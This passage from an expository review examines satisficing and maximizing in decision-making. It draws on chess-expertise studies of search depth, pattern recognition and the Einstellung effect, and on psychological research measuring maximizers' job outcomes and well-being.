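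The case for this view is clearest when there is no more searching to avoid. Suppose someone has two job offers that are both above her standard and differ only in pay. If she takes the lower-paid job, she may have a reason, such as wanting to avoid her friends' envy. Then that job is better for her overall, and she has still maximized. If she has no reason, her choice looks like a mistake. She would be content with the job because it is good enough, but that doesn't explain why she turned down the better one.

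Hansson and Mayer (1988) make a similar point about planning in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*. A general must choose between a colonel who will produce a brilliant, safe battle plan in three days and one who will produce a somewhat risky plan in under three hours. If both plans were ready, the general would almost certainly take the brilliant one. But if time is short, he should choose the quicker colonel, because the delay counts against the better plan.

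David Schmidtz's *Rationality within Reason* (1992) explains why satisficing can be sensible even for someone who wants to do as well as possible. Finding a house is a local goal, and settling on a good enough house frees a person to pursue everything else she cares about. She can satisfice about houses while she optimizes about her life as a whole. Her reason to stop searching comes from her other goals rather than from the house hunt.

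Michael Slote took the other side in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). One of his examples is an office worker who has had a good lunch and, by mid-afternoon, is neither hungry nor full. There are free snacks in a fridge beside his desk, and he would enjoy one. He goes without one because he feels fine as he is, not because he is on a diet, too busy or afraid of spoiling his dinner. Slote thought this need not be irrational, even though the worker himself agrees that a snack would make his afternoon slightly better.

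A defender of the reduction can reply that the worker must value moderation, or being left in peace, more than the snack. But if the defender can add any motive after the choice, then every possible choice maximizes something, and the claim that people maximize no longer rules anything out. In the same way, every sequence of coin tosses looked like a 30-bit success when the objective was chosen after seeing the tosses.

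Another difficulty for the reduction goes back to Simon's playgrounds in Milwaukee. To subtract the burden of searching from its benefits, a person has to measure both on the same scale. If she can't say how many evening hours a better house is worth, she has no total to maximize. She can still decide that the house must have three bedrooms and that the search must end by June. A defender of the reduction can answer that whenever she stops searching, she reveals the rate at which she trades time for a better house, but she might not reveal the same rate twice.

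Even when search counts against the result on a common scale, "maximizing" can't mean guaranteeing the best net result. Hansson and Mayer consider a procedure whose own computing time counts against it. To guarantee the best solution, it could not take any step that was not part of the solution, because a procedure that skipped that step would do better. But without looking elsewhere, it can't know that there was no shorter path. They recommend aiming for the highest expected result instead, as the reservation rule does. That rule is best only on average, so a chooser who stops at 0.82 may well have missed a 0.99 on the next look.

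The two sides disagree about why people stop searching, and the reason affects what happens when looking takes less effort. Suppose Byron's chooser and Slote's both have a standard of 0.8 when each look takes 0.02 worth of effort, so they behave identically. If the effort then falls to 0.0002, Byron's chooser, who was only saving effort, should raise her standard to 0.98, while Slote's, who was content with 0.8, has no reason to change. So knowing that someone stops at good enough doesn't let us predict how good their results will be under new conditions unless we also know what sets their standard.

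### The option that never came up

The reservation rule gets the most out of the options the option generator supplies, but those options may be poor. Suppose a chooser's ideas are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, although the full set of options goes up to 1. If each look subtracts 0.02 from the result, the same reasoning gives a reservation value of about 0.36. On average, the chooser looks 3.5 times, accepts an option worth about 0.43, and is left with about 0.36 after subtracting for the looks. No stopping rule would do better with these ideas, but someone whose ideas covered the full range would be left with 0.80 on average.

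The result is worse if the chooser does not realise how weak the ideas are. Someone who holds out for 0.8 with a generator that never goes above 0.5 will search forever. Simon's satisficer lowers the standard after repeated failures, which ends the search but does not supply the better options that the generator misses. To find those, the chooser needs Simon's other remedy, widening the search.

A program searching a game can list every legal move, and alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that provably can't change the result. People rarely start with a complete list. Gobet's 24-year-old amateur never considered the winning bishop capture as a move to play, so he skipped it without any argument against it.

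### The first idea that steers the rest

A misleading first idea can do more damage to a person's search than to an alpha-beta search. The program wastes time on the poor move, but it still examines the alternatives until it can rule them out. If its time is fixed, it may not look as far ahead and may therefore choose a worse move. The chess experts whom Bilalić and colleagues studied, by contrast, hardly looked beyond the mate they had already found.

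This breaks the reservation value's assumption that each look is a fresh draw. Suppose a chooser's first idea is worth 0.6. If the next five ideas were fresh draws from the full range, the chance that none was better would be only 8% (0.6^5), so after five failures the chooser might reasonably suspect that 0.6 is close to the best available. But if all five were variations on the first idea, they would probably have failed to beat it whatever other options existed. After six looks, the chooser has learned little about those other options and may lower the standard for no good reason.

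A good first idea has the opposite effect. Helsgaun's route gave the Korean team a strict limit from the start, so Concorde could discard groups of routes sooner. The team didn't have to assume the route was the best, because they used the bounds to test it.

### When looking at everything picks the wrong option

More search can also lead to a worse choice if the evaluations are unreliable. James Smith and Robert Winkler described part of the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose someone estimates the value of every option and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the top option is more likely to be one that was overestimated, so on average it turns out to be worth less than its estimate.

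In a simple case, three options are all worth 0, and the errors in estimating them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With ten options, the chooser expects 1.54 on average and gets 0, though each estimate was unbiased when made.

Disappointment doesn't always mean that the chooser should have searched less. In the table, the true values differ too, with an average of 0 and the same spread as the errors. It shows the average results as the chooser examines more options.

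| Options examined | Estimate for the chosen option | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

As the number of options grows, the chosen option's true value rises, but so does the amount by which the chooser overestimates it. Someone who examines a hundred options therefore ends up with a better one than someone who examines fewer, but is more disappointed with it.

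Searching more can lead to a worse choice when the extra options are harder to judge than the original ones. Suppose a chooser has one familiar option, known to be worth 1, and some unfamiliar options that are all worth 0. The chooser's estimates of the unfamiliar options have errors with a standard deviation of 1. One unfamiliar option has a 16% chance of looking better than the familiar one. With three, the chance that at least one looks better is 40%, and with ten it is 82%. With a hundred it is almost certain, so a chooser who examines everything and picks the highest estimate gets a result close to 0, while one who examines only the familiar option gets 1.

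A master who considers three moves he can judge well may have this advantage over an amateur who tries to score every move on the board. Alpha-beta pruning doesn't protect against overrated positions either, because it chooses the same move as a full search.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate before comparing options. The chooser should move it towards the value they would have expected without it, and move it further if it is less reliable. In the table above, where values and errors have the same spread, this means halving every estimate. The chooser still picks the same option but no longer expects too much from it.

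The adjustment changes the choice between the familiar and unfamiliar options. A chooser who knew that the unfamiliar options were generally worth about 0, and hardly differed in value, would give their estimates almost no weight and keep the familiar one. More options would then do no harm. But the adjustment requires knowing how far to trust each estimate, which is hard when the options are unfamiliar. It also corrects only for errors in estimating the right objective, and a proxy objective can lead to a bad choice even if the chooser measures it perfectly.

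## How to read the evidence on chess experts

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how chess players find good moves while considering only a few. Chess suits this research because it has a clear objective and a rating scale for skill, and because analysts and programs can check how good a move was.

### De Groot's grandmasters

Much of this research goes back to Adriaan de Groot's thinking-aloud experiment, published in Dutch in 1946. He mainly compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are strong players but well below the top. ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* puts average club players at around 1,600 Elo and grandmasters at 2,500 or more. Candidate masters are rated between 2,000 and 2,200. Nobody had an Elo rating in the 1940s, but Gobet cites later estimates that put De Groot's grandmasters between 2,560 and 2,690 in their best years, among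 the strongest players in the world.

On the chess problem that De Groot used most, five grandmasters examined 35 positions on average and five candidate masters examined 31. Their longest lines were also similar, at 6.8 and 6.6 plies. Yet the grandmasters chose much better moves, averaging 4.8 on Gobet's 0-to-5 scale, compared with 2.6 for the candidate masters. They also took less time, 9.6 minutes compared with 12.8.

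These figures are good evidence that two groups can search about the same amount yet choose moves of very different quality. They are much weaker evidence that skilled players in general search no more than others. Dennis Holding objected that De Groot had too few players to detect a difference, and the spread of the data supports him. By a rough calculation from that spread, grandmasters in general might examine anywhere from 27 fewer positions than candidate masters to 35 more.

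De Groot's result also doesn't apply to beginners, although people often cite it as if it did. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, who ran the eye-movement study described earlier, complained in a 2008 paper subtitled *Sixty Years of Citing de Groot* that writers on expertise often claim De Groot found no difference between the searches of experts and novices. When the three psychologists gave De Groot's problem to experts and novices, they found clear differences. The word "amateur" makes the mistake easy. Gobet writes that De Groot's top players and amateurs hardly differed in how they searched, and a reader could miss that most of these amateurs were about 600 rating points above the average rated player.

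### Forty-eight players and one position

In 1986, Gobet gave the same problem to 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels. The table shows the averages.

| | Masters | Candidate masters | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo range | 2200–2450 | 2000–2200 | 1800–2000 | 1600–1800 |
| Quality of chosen move (0–5) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Minutes taken | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| First moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
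| Positions examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Average depth (plies) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Longest line (plies) | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |

The masters chose clearly better moves than the class A and class B players. Only 15 of the 48 found the winning bishop capture, and two chose moves that lose.

The masters examined about 18 positions for each first move they considered, and the class A players about 9. After finishing one line, the masters usually went straight back to the same first move and tried another continuation. The class A players more often switched to a different first move and came back to the original one later.

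The groups did not differ reliably in the number of positions examined, meaning that chance could easily have produced the gaps. The true averages may still differ. The class B players examined about 24 fewer positions than the masters, but individual players ranged from 4 positions to 177, and groups of 12 are too small to show whether a gap of 24 is real. The differences in first moves and average depth are better established, although even there the only reliable differences were between the masters and one of the weaker groups. Class B players compete in tournaments, so this study has no beginners either.

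Average search depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 Elo points, which may partly explain why stronger players chose better moves. But something other than the amount of search also helped them. Rating explained 29% of the variation in move quality, and it still explained 18% after Gobet controlled for average depth, longest line and number of positions. Gobet thinks the remaining advantage probably came partly from the ability to recognise patterns, but he did not measure that directly.

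The longest line, 23 plies, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that he kept going because he could not judge the positions he reached, and stopped only at a very simple endgame. A player who can judge the final positions needs to look no more than nine plies ahead to see that White has a decisive advantage. On this account, a master can search less deeply because he evaluates positions better and so knows when to stop.

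### Harder positions, longer searches

Other studies have found that stronger players do search more. According to Gobet, Neil Charness found in 1981 that average search depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 rating points. Charness's players were rated between 1284 and 2004, so even the best were far below De Groot's grandmasters.

Pertti Saariluoma's 1990 study extended the range of skill upwards. He gave players up to ten minutes to find a move in positions with tactical opportunities. The amount of search rose with skill and then fell. Masters rated around 2,200 examined an average of 52 positions, to an average depth of 5.1 moves. The two strongest players, an international master (the title below grandmaster) and a grandmaster, averaged 23 positions and 3.6 moves. The fall depends on just those two players, too few to establish that the very best players search less.

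The difficulty of the positions may explain some of the disagreement. A master who easily sees the right move doesn't need a long search, so Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used complex positions. Stronger players searched deeper and faster and examined more positions, and the figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. When the same players had only ten seconds to decide, they behaved as theories of pattern recognition predict. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts can search extensively or rely on rapid evaluation, and choose according to the task.

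A small search in one experiment doesn't establish the limit of what an expert can do, because that position may not have required more search.

Speed of search varies too. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) compared eleven grandmasters and international masters with eleven weaker players on two positions. The stronger group searched faster, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in earlier studies. Two players who each think for ten minutes may therefore examine quite different numbers of positions. Connors and colleagues nevertheless found that their results supported De Groot's overall conclusions.

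Gobet attributes these mixed results to two opposite effects of learning on search. Strong players have learned thousands of arrangements of pieces. Some arrangements bring to mind a promising move or a whole sequence, which makes it easier to look far ahead. Some also bring to mind a judgement of which side is better, which makes looking ahead less necessary. If players learn the moves first and the judgements later, search should increase with skill and then decline.

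This would account for Saariluoma's curve, but Gobet already knew those results when he developed the explanation. The masters in his own study searched deeper on average than the weaker players, and he suggests that they were not yet strong enough to show the decline. A study with many grandmasters and positions of several levels of difficulty would test the idea better.

### Where ninety rating points came from

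Becoming a chess master takes years, so chess researchers usually compare different people instead of following the same people as they improve. Van Opheusden and colleagues could follow the same people because their four-in-a-row game was new to everyone.

To find out where their 30 players' gain of about 90 Elo points over five sessions came from, the researchers used the program that they had fitted to each player's moves. They looked at three features of its settings:

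- planning depth;
- the rate at which the program overlooked patterns of pieces, which they interpret as lapses of attention;
- heuristic quality, or how closely the program's quick scores for positions matched the positions' true values.

| Change from the first session to the fifth | Effect on Elo | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper planning | +36 | 11 |
| Fewer overlooked patterns | +46 | 12 |
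| Heuristic quality | −6.6 | 3.5 |

The three effects add up to about 75 points, which leaves some of the gain unexplained. Deeper planning clearly contributed. Estimated depth increased by about one move over the five sessions, even though the players played faster in the later ones.

The estimated contribution from attention was at least as large. A player who overlooks three enemy pieces in a row will misjudge every continuation that leaves them there, however far ahead he looks. Van Opheusden and colleagues also found that stronger players were better at rebuilding positions from memory, specifically at placing the patterns that the program uses to score positions. They suggest that seeing the board more accurately lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time. If so, experts search deeper partly because they recognize patterns better, and the two explanations of expertise are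 compatible.

Heuristic quality did not improve in the laboratory, perhaps because the players already had a good idea of which patterns mattered. To see whether the results held outside the laboratory, the researchers studied 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a mobile app. These users also planned deeper and overlooked less as they gained experience. Their heuristics started out poorer than the laboratory players' and did improve.

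Chess may depend more on this third kind of learning. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) call four-in-a-row a relatively simple game, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of less obvious features to matter more in chess and Go.

The division of the 90 points also depends on the fitted program playing much as the player does. In one test, observers who knew the game watched short sequences of moves and guessed whether people or the program had played them. They were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers can't rule out that people use patterns the program lacks, but the link between expertise and depth persisted when they tried other versions of the program.

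The time-limit experiment described earlier separates depth from results more sharply. Between the shortest limit and the longest, estimated depth rose by about 0.6 moves, while estimated playing strength fell by about 30 Elo points, though the margin of error includes no change.

The researchers suggested that extra oversights could have cancelled the benefit of greater depth, and the five-session experiment allows a rough check. There, about one extra move of depth was worth 36 points, and a drop of nearly five percentage points in overlooked patterns was worth 46. At the same rates, the players in the timed games would have gained about 22 points from the extra depth and lost about 39 from the increase of about four percentage points in overlooked patterns. The explanation is therefore at least arithmetically plausible. But both estimates come from the same program, so the calculation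 doesn't confirm that people really overlooked more.

### What extra thinking time buys

Online chess provides far more games than any laboratory could. In the 2025 paper *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues studied two positions that had come up often on the website Lichess, with more than 12,000 recorded choices for each.

They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much thinking would help in each position. They compared its top-ranked move after searching one ply ahead with its top-ranked move after searching 15. In the first position the two moves were the same, so a quick look was enough. In the second, the deeper search found a different move, which raised the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

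The games ranged from one minute per player to 15 minutes per player with ten seconds added after each move. In the first position, extra time made no difference to the quality of the moves. In the second, players in slower games thought for longer and chose better moves, but the improvement levelled off. Weaker players improved most. The strongest players also improved, but they already chose quite good moves in the fastest games.

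Players choose how fast a game they want, so those in slow games may differ from those in fast ones in other ways. Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore also compared moves by the time left on the player's clock and got much the same results. They acknowledge that two positions is a small sample. Still, the contrast between them helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about the value of search, because a researcher who had tested only the first position would have concluded that thinking time is useless.

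Russek (2025) found that chess players generally spend more time on a move when deeper search would bring a larger benefit. They are thus selective about when they search as well as which continuations they look at.

*Adaptive decision making in the wild* reports that winners found the best move more often than their opponents did in highly critical positions, while the gap was much the same across all the less critical ones. It concludes that winners understand better when to use their limited time. A simpler reading is that a mistake in a critical position by definition does serious damage, so the player who makes it is likely to lose. Some difference would therefore appear even if both players allocated their time equally well and one was merely lucky.

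### The good move that hides a better one

The *Einstellung effect*, named after the German word for a mental set, occurs when a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. People who had solved five puzzles by one method usually kept using it when a shorter method would work. When he then gave them a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that had not done the practice puzzles.

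In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested whether chess experts make the same mistake. They showed 34 players a position in which White can force mate in five moves by a famous manoeuvre called smothered mate, or in three by a less familiar route. They asked the players to find the shortest way to win and set no time limit.

Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop on a different square, so that only the shorter mate was possible. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second version. The table gives the percentage of players who found the shorter mate.

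| Level | Both mates possible | Only the shorter mate possible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100 | not needed |
| International masters | 50 | 100 |
| Masters | 18 | 100 |
| Candidate masters | 0 | 100 |
| Class A | not tested | 63 |
| Class B | not tested | 13 |
| Class C (average players) | not tested | 0 |

Every player who missed the shorter mate found it once the familiar one was removed. With both mates on the board, candidate masters did no better than average players given only the shorter one, and masters did about as well as class B players. The familiar idea reduced the experts' performance to that of players about 600 Elo points weaker.

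Twelve other experts, who had seen both solutions, predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate, and one said, "You will have to find a harder problem than this."

The players who failed to find the shorter mate all noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Although they had unlimited time, they typically looked for only eight or nine seconds before giving the smothered mate as their answer. Those who found the shorter mate had looked for about as long. Judged by their answers alone, the unsuccessful players would look like satisficers, although they had been trying to find the shortest mate.

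These players fell short only because the instruction made the number of moves part of the objective. In the second experiment, players looked for the best move, as in a real game, in four positions where the familiar move gave a clear advantage and another move gave a greater one. In one position, the familiar move wins some material and the better one forces mate. Grandmasters and international masters found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Again, each group performed about as well as players rated 600 points lower who had no familiar move to distract them.

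Stronger players were more likely to think of the best move immediately, before the familiar one. When they did think of the familiar move first, they were more likely to go on to find the best one. In the three positions where players differed in what they saw first, the top group found the best move in 11 of 12 such cases, the masters in 13 of 24 and the candidate masters in 11 of 32.

The third experiment produced a different sort of error. Twelve specialists in one opening saw a position where the standard plan works, then one where a bishop on another square makes the plan bad. The third position kept the bishop on that square, but other changes made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters chose it, and none of the seven other players did. Most of those seven had thought of the plan but rejected it for a reason that no longer applied. Their error was in evaluating the idea,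 whereas with the smothered mate the better idea had never come to mind.

Sheridan and Reingold gave 17 chess experts and 17 novices one problem in which the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder, and none of the experts chose it. The experts checked well enough to reject a bad first idea, but often not well enough to replace a good one with the best. Such a player is likely to lose the difference between a good move and the best move, which can range from trivial to a missed checkmate.

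### How near the best experts come

Computer programs can check thousands of moves from real games, which would be impractical for a panel of grandmasters. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* discusses one such analysis, published by Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst in 2003. They examined games by top grandmasters and counted a move as a blunder if a strong program rated it at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's own choice.

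| Type of game | Thinking time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold (without sight of the board) | about as fast as rapid | 7.63 |

At the classical rate, a grandmaster makes about one such blunder in 200 moves, or one every five games if a game lasts 40 moves. That is very few blunders for players who examine a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

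Chabris and Hearst called the increase in blunders from classical to rapid games substantial and took it as evidence that search matters. Gobet replied that blunders rose by only 36.5% when thinking time fell to less than a sixth, which he took as a sign that these players depend mainly on recognising patterns. He also pointed out that nobody can say whether 36.5% is large without a precise prediction or a comparable figure for weaker players. The data show that extra time helps the best players avoid blunders, but not how much of their skill comes from search.

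Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams provide similar evidence. He played four to eight opponents at once, so he had less time for each game. Gobet reports that Kasparov's median performance in these matches was still 2,682 Elo points, well within the grandmaster range.

However, a count of blunders is a poor measure of how close someone comes to the best possible play. As Gobet notes, it captures gross tactical mistakes, while top players probably lose more games through an accumulation of small errors. If each of a player's moves is a tenth of a pawn worse than the best one, the errors add up to about four pawns over 40 moves, even though none of them is a blunder by Chabris and Hearst's definition.

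Ratings suggest that even the best humans could play considerably better. ChessBase gives Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player, about 2,850 points. The two programs that Sheridan and Reingold consulted for their 2013 study were rated about 3,000. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 150 points below an opponent will score about 30%. This is only a rough guide, because people and programs mostly earn their ratings against different opponents. But it shows that someone can be among the best human players, and hardly ever blunder, yet still fall well short of the best play available.

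The programs are also an imperfect standard, so as they improve, estimates of how close experts come to the best possible play will probably fall, even if the experts play as they did before.

### The same number of moves, a different result

De Groot's candidate masters and Gobet's masters considered similar numbers of first moves in the same position, averaging 3.4 and 3.2 respectively. But the candidate masters' moves scored 2.6 out of 5, while the masters' scored 4.6. Evidently, a player who considers few moves can still find the best one but isn't guaranteed to find a good one.

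The difference lies largely in what the players already know. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) tried to quantify one part of this knowledge, the standard sequences of opening moves. They examined 76,562 games to see how long players of different strengths followed known sequences before departing from them. Combining the results with assumptions about the number of alternatives at each turn, they estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

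Chassy and Gobet call such knowledge "compiled search". Other players have analysed these openings and tested them in competition over many decades. A master who plays the tenth move of a known sequence without thinking is using the results of that enormous search, even though the master searches nothing at that moment.

This knowledge does not carry over fully to unfamiliar positions. Chassy and Gobet describe an experiment in which players solved problems from openings they specialised in and from openings they did not play. Outside their own openings, they performed about 200 Elo points worse, so a grandmaster played like a master. An expert's selective search can thus be excellent in one part of the game and noticeably weaker in another, even if the expert considers the same number of moves.

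The chess evidence therefore supports the limited conclusion that selective search can come close to maximizing outcomes when the chooser has learned which options are promising and how to judge them. A short search and a wish to find the best move don't show that the result was close to the best in a particular case, since the candidate masters who missed the three-move mate had both.

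## How to read the evidence on people who want the best

In the chess experiments, the researchers told the players what to aim for. In everyday choices, people also differ in whether they want the best. One person visits every shop in town to find the best kettle, while another buys the first one that looks all right. Since 2002, psychologists have used questionnaires to tell these people apart, and one of their best-known findings is that "maximizers" get better-paid jobs than "satisficers" but are less happy with them. Many of the questionnaires ask about wanting the best and searching widely together, so it is hard to know which of the two the findings are about.

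### Thirteen statements, one score

In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) turned Simon's distinction between two ways of choosing into a measure of personality. They gave questionnaires to 1,747 people, including students, health-care workers, people at a railway station and people waiting for jury service. Everyone rated a list of statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The researchers kept 13 statements as the Maximization Scale, and a person's score is the average of their ratings on those statements.

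They also ran a factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. The 13 statements fell into three groups.

| Group | Statements | Example | Correlation of each statement with the whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching among alternatives | 6 | "When I watch TV, I channel surf" | 0.33 to 0.46 |
| Finding decisions hard | 4 | "Renting videos is really difficult" | 0.31 to 0.46 |
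| High standards | 3 | "I never settle for second best" | 0.20 to 0.28 |

The statements about high standards come closest to describing a maximizing aim, but there are only three of them, and they fit the scale worst. And one of the three is about trying to imagine all the other possibilities, which sounds more like searching.

Schwartz and colleagues nevertheless used only the total score, so very different people can get the same result. Suppose one person insists on the best without much searching or agonizing, and rates each of the three statements about standards 7 and each of the other ten 3. Another doesn't care about the best but dithers a good deal, and rates each of the three 1 and the other ten 4.8 on average. Both score 3.92, almost exactly the average in the original study.

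People with higher total scores reported more regret and depression and less happiness. Part of this link may come from the wording of the statements. One is about often fantasizing about a quite different life, and an unhappy person might well agree with it whether or not they look for the best when they choose things.

Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, report that Nenkov and colleagues scored the three groups of questions separately, using answers from more than 5,000 people. People who searched more or found decisions harder tended to have more regret and lower life satisfaction. High standards were linked to some regret, but not to depression, happiness or life satisfaction. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) wrote a new questionnaire that concentrated on wanting the best, and scores on it did not correlate with life satisfaction either.

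The statements about hard decisions probably measure a different trait, indecisiveness. Cheek and Goebel (2020), in *What does it mean to maximize?*, gave 639 people a longer questionnaire on decision difficulty and another on indecisiveness. Scores on the two correlated at 0.85 or more, which suggests that they measure much the same thing.

### The students who earned $7,430 more

The finding about better-paid jobs comes from *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006). In November 2001, 548 students at 11 colleges and universities, most of them in their final year, rated 11 statements from the Maximization Scale as they began looking for work. They answered more questions in February, while applying and interviewing, and again in May, when many were accepting offers.

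Iyengar and colleagues split the students at the middle score, calling the upper half maximizers and the lower half satisficers. Among students who had accepted a job, the average starting salary was $44,515 for maximizers and $37,085 for satisficers. But the maximizers were less satisfied with their offers, rating their satisfaction at 7.02 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.58 for the satisficers. Maximizers also felt more stressed, worried and pessimistic throughout the search.

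The link between score and salary remained when the researchers controlled for university rank, grades, subject, age and sex, but judging by its degrees of freedom, that analysis covered only about 125 of the 548 students. Salaries varied widely within each half, with a standard deviation of about $13,400. If salaries in each half followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen maximizer would earn more than a randomly chosen satisficer about 65% of the time.

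The score combines all three groups of statements, so the study can't separate wanting the best from searching more. The students who got higher salaries may have refused to settle, looked at more jobs, or done both. Splitting the sample by score doesn't help, because each half contains all three kinds of student.

At universities outside the top 15, the typical maximizer planned to apply for 20 jobs and the typical satisficer for 10, while at the top 15 both planned to apply for 30. Students with higher maximizing scores did not get significantly more interviews or offers, so the number of offers does not explain their higher pay. Part of the difference in pay seems to come from maximizers' greater reliance on outside sources of information, such as career services, company rankings, family advice and comparison with other students. Students who relied on these sources more earned more.

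Maximizers' higher salaries could mean that they searched better or that they wanted something different. A student who consults rankings of top companies may care more about pay than one who wants to work near home. If the second student takes a lower-paid job near home, she earns less but may have better met her own objective. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure working conditions, coworkers or prospects for promotion. They also measured satisfaction around the time students accepted their offers, before the students could know what the jobs were like.

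In this study, students with higher scores on a mixed scale found jobs with higher starting salaries. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a 2024 review, still cites the study for the claim that maximizers make objectively better decisions, which is broader than this result supports.

### The shopper who buys the top-rated product

By 2016 there were 11 published questionnaires on maximizing, based on differing definitions of it. Cheek and Schwartz proposed a definition that requires both the goal of choosing the best option and the strategy of seeking out alternatives and comparing them. Regret and difficulty in deciding may cause maximizing or result from it, but they are not part of this definition.

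Cheek and Schwartz give the example of a shopper who wants the best product and buys the one rated highest by *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products. In their view, she is not a maximizer, because she does not search among the alternatives herself.

She has a maximizing aim but searches very selectively. If the magazine's tests are good and its criteria match hers, she may also reliably get excellent products. A chess master who wants the best move but considers only three would likewise hardly count as a maximizer under Cheek and Schwartz's definition. They can use the word this way, but findings about "maximizers" in their sense don't necessarily apply to people who want the best and search little.

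Their definition of the goal also requires more than high standards. A maximizer who has found a flat that meets a high standard may still keep looking in case there is a better one.

Dalal and colleagues had taken almost the opposite view in 2015. They defined maximizers as people "unwilling to reduce their standards when making decisions" and left search out of the definition. The chooser in the earlier table holds out for an option worth 0.99 and takes the first one she finds. Cheek and Schwartz would call her a satisficer with a very high standard, but Dalal and colleagues would call her a maximizer if she refuses to lower that standard.

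Dalal and colleagues argued that questions about search really measure a "rational" style of deciding, which includes a thorough search for alternatives. They therefore expected answers about search to correlate with a questionnaire on rational style more strongly than other measures of maximizing did, but their data did not show this. Cheek and Schwartz replied that the questionnaire mostly asks about thinking carefully. They added that economists expected a rational chooser to search thoroughly, so calling search rational is a reason to keep it in the definition of maximizing.

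The two camps differ less in how they measure maximizing than in how they define it. Cheek and Schwartz recommend measuring the goal of getting the best with the seven-statement questionnaire that Dalal and colleagues developed. One of its statements is "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes", so even this questionnaire partly measures persistence.

Hughes and Scholer (2017), in *When Wanting the Best Goes Right or Wrong*, also treat wanting the best as central to maximizing, but they think some strategies for pursuing it are better than others. Hughes followed this up in his thesis, *Adaptive and Maladaptive Maximizing* (2018), by studying people who habitually evaluate and compare things. Their frustration during a choice was linked to how they searched rather than to their high standards. A further experiment suggested that they were frustrated partly because they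 went back to options they had already dismissed. If so, the number of options someone examines is a poor guide to how unpleasant the search will be. Looking once at each of ten flats may be much less frustrating than looking at five and reconsidering the first one every evening.

### Measuring the two apart

*When Choice Is A Double-Edged Sword* (Cheek and Ward, 2019) measured the goal of getting the best separately from the search strategy, in five studies with 1,479 people in total. People who wanted the best tended to have positive experiences of choice and beliefs about it, while people who searched extensively tended to have negative ones. This would explain why maximizers value having a choice even though choosing often makes them miserable. The results don't show that searching causes the misery, since people who are already anxious about a decision may search more.

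An experiment can deal with that problem by randomly assigning people to a maximizing frame of mind. Cheek and Schwartz report that Ma and Roese did this in 2014 and found that it increased regret and made people more likely to return products. But Ma and Roese defined the frame of mind as both wanting the best and comparing options, so we can't tell from their experiments which of the two caused these effects.

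Two conference posters by critics of the two-component model tested it more directly. They reasoned that if a maximizer must both have high standards and search extensively, the two should interact, meaning that the effect of one should depend on the level of the other. Sassaman and Dalal (2018), in *Who are Maximizers, Really?*, looked for such interactions in groups of 81 and 253 students and found none of those they expected. The outcomes in the smaller group included how long the students searched and how much of the available information they looked at.

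In their poster *Understanding the Construct Maximizing*, Dowden, Dalal and Sassaman tested 26 interactions in data from two further groups of students. Five were statistically significant, but only two of those took the predicted form. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of 26 tests would be significant by chance. They also tested the rival idea that high standards affect outcomes by making people search more, and 9 of the 20 effects they tested went in the expected direction.

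These results count against the idea that the combination has a special effect of its own, but they are weaker evidence against the definition. If wanting the best and searching each add something separately, people with both will differ most from people with neither, even without an interaction. Interactions are also hard to detect in a group as small as 81 students. As for the rival idea, Dowden and colleagues note that they did not test other possible chains of cause and effect. For example, searching might raise people's standards by showing them what is available.

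Some psychologists now sort people into four types instead of giving them a single score. Mixed maximizers want the best and search widely, goal-oriented maximizers want the best but don't search widely, strategy-oriented maximizers search widely but don't insist on the best, and non-maximizers do neither. The shopper who relies on *Consumer Reports* is goal-oriented, while someone who loves comparing phones but would be content with any decent one is strategy-oriented. The four types are still a proposal, and the predictions about how each type fares need testing.

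Recent papers differ on whether to separate the goal of getting the best from the search through options. *Too Many Doors, and Too Few*, a study of career decisions among young Chinese adults, describes separating the two as current practice and attributes most of the link between maximizing and regret to the search. But *Validation of the Maximizing Tendency Scale in a Spanish Nursing Population*, from December 2025, still treats maximizing as a single trait.

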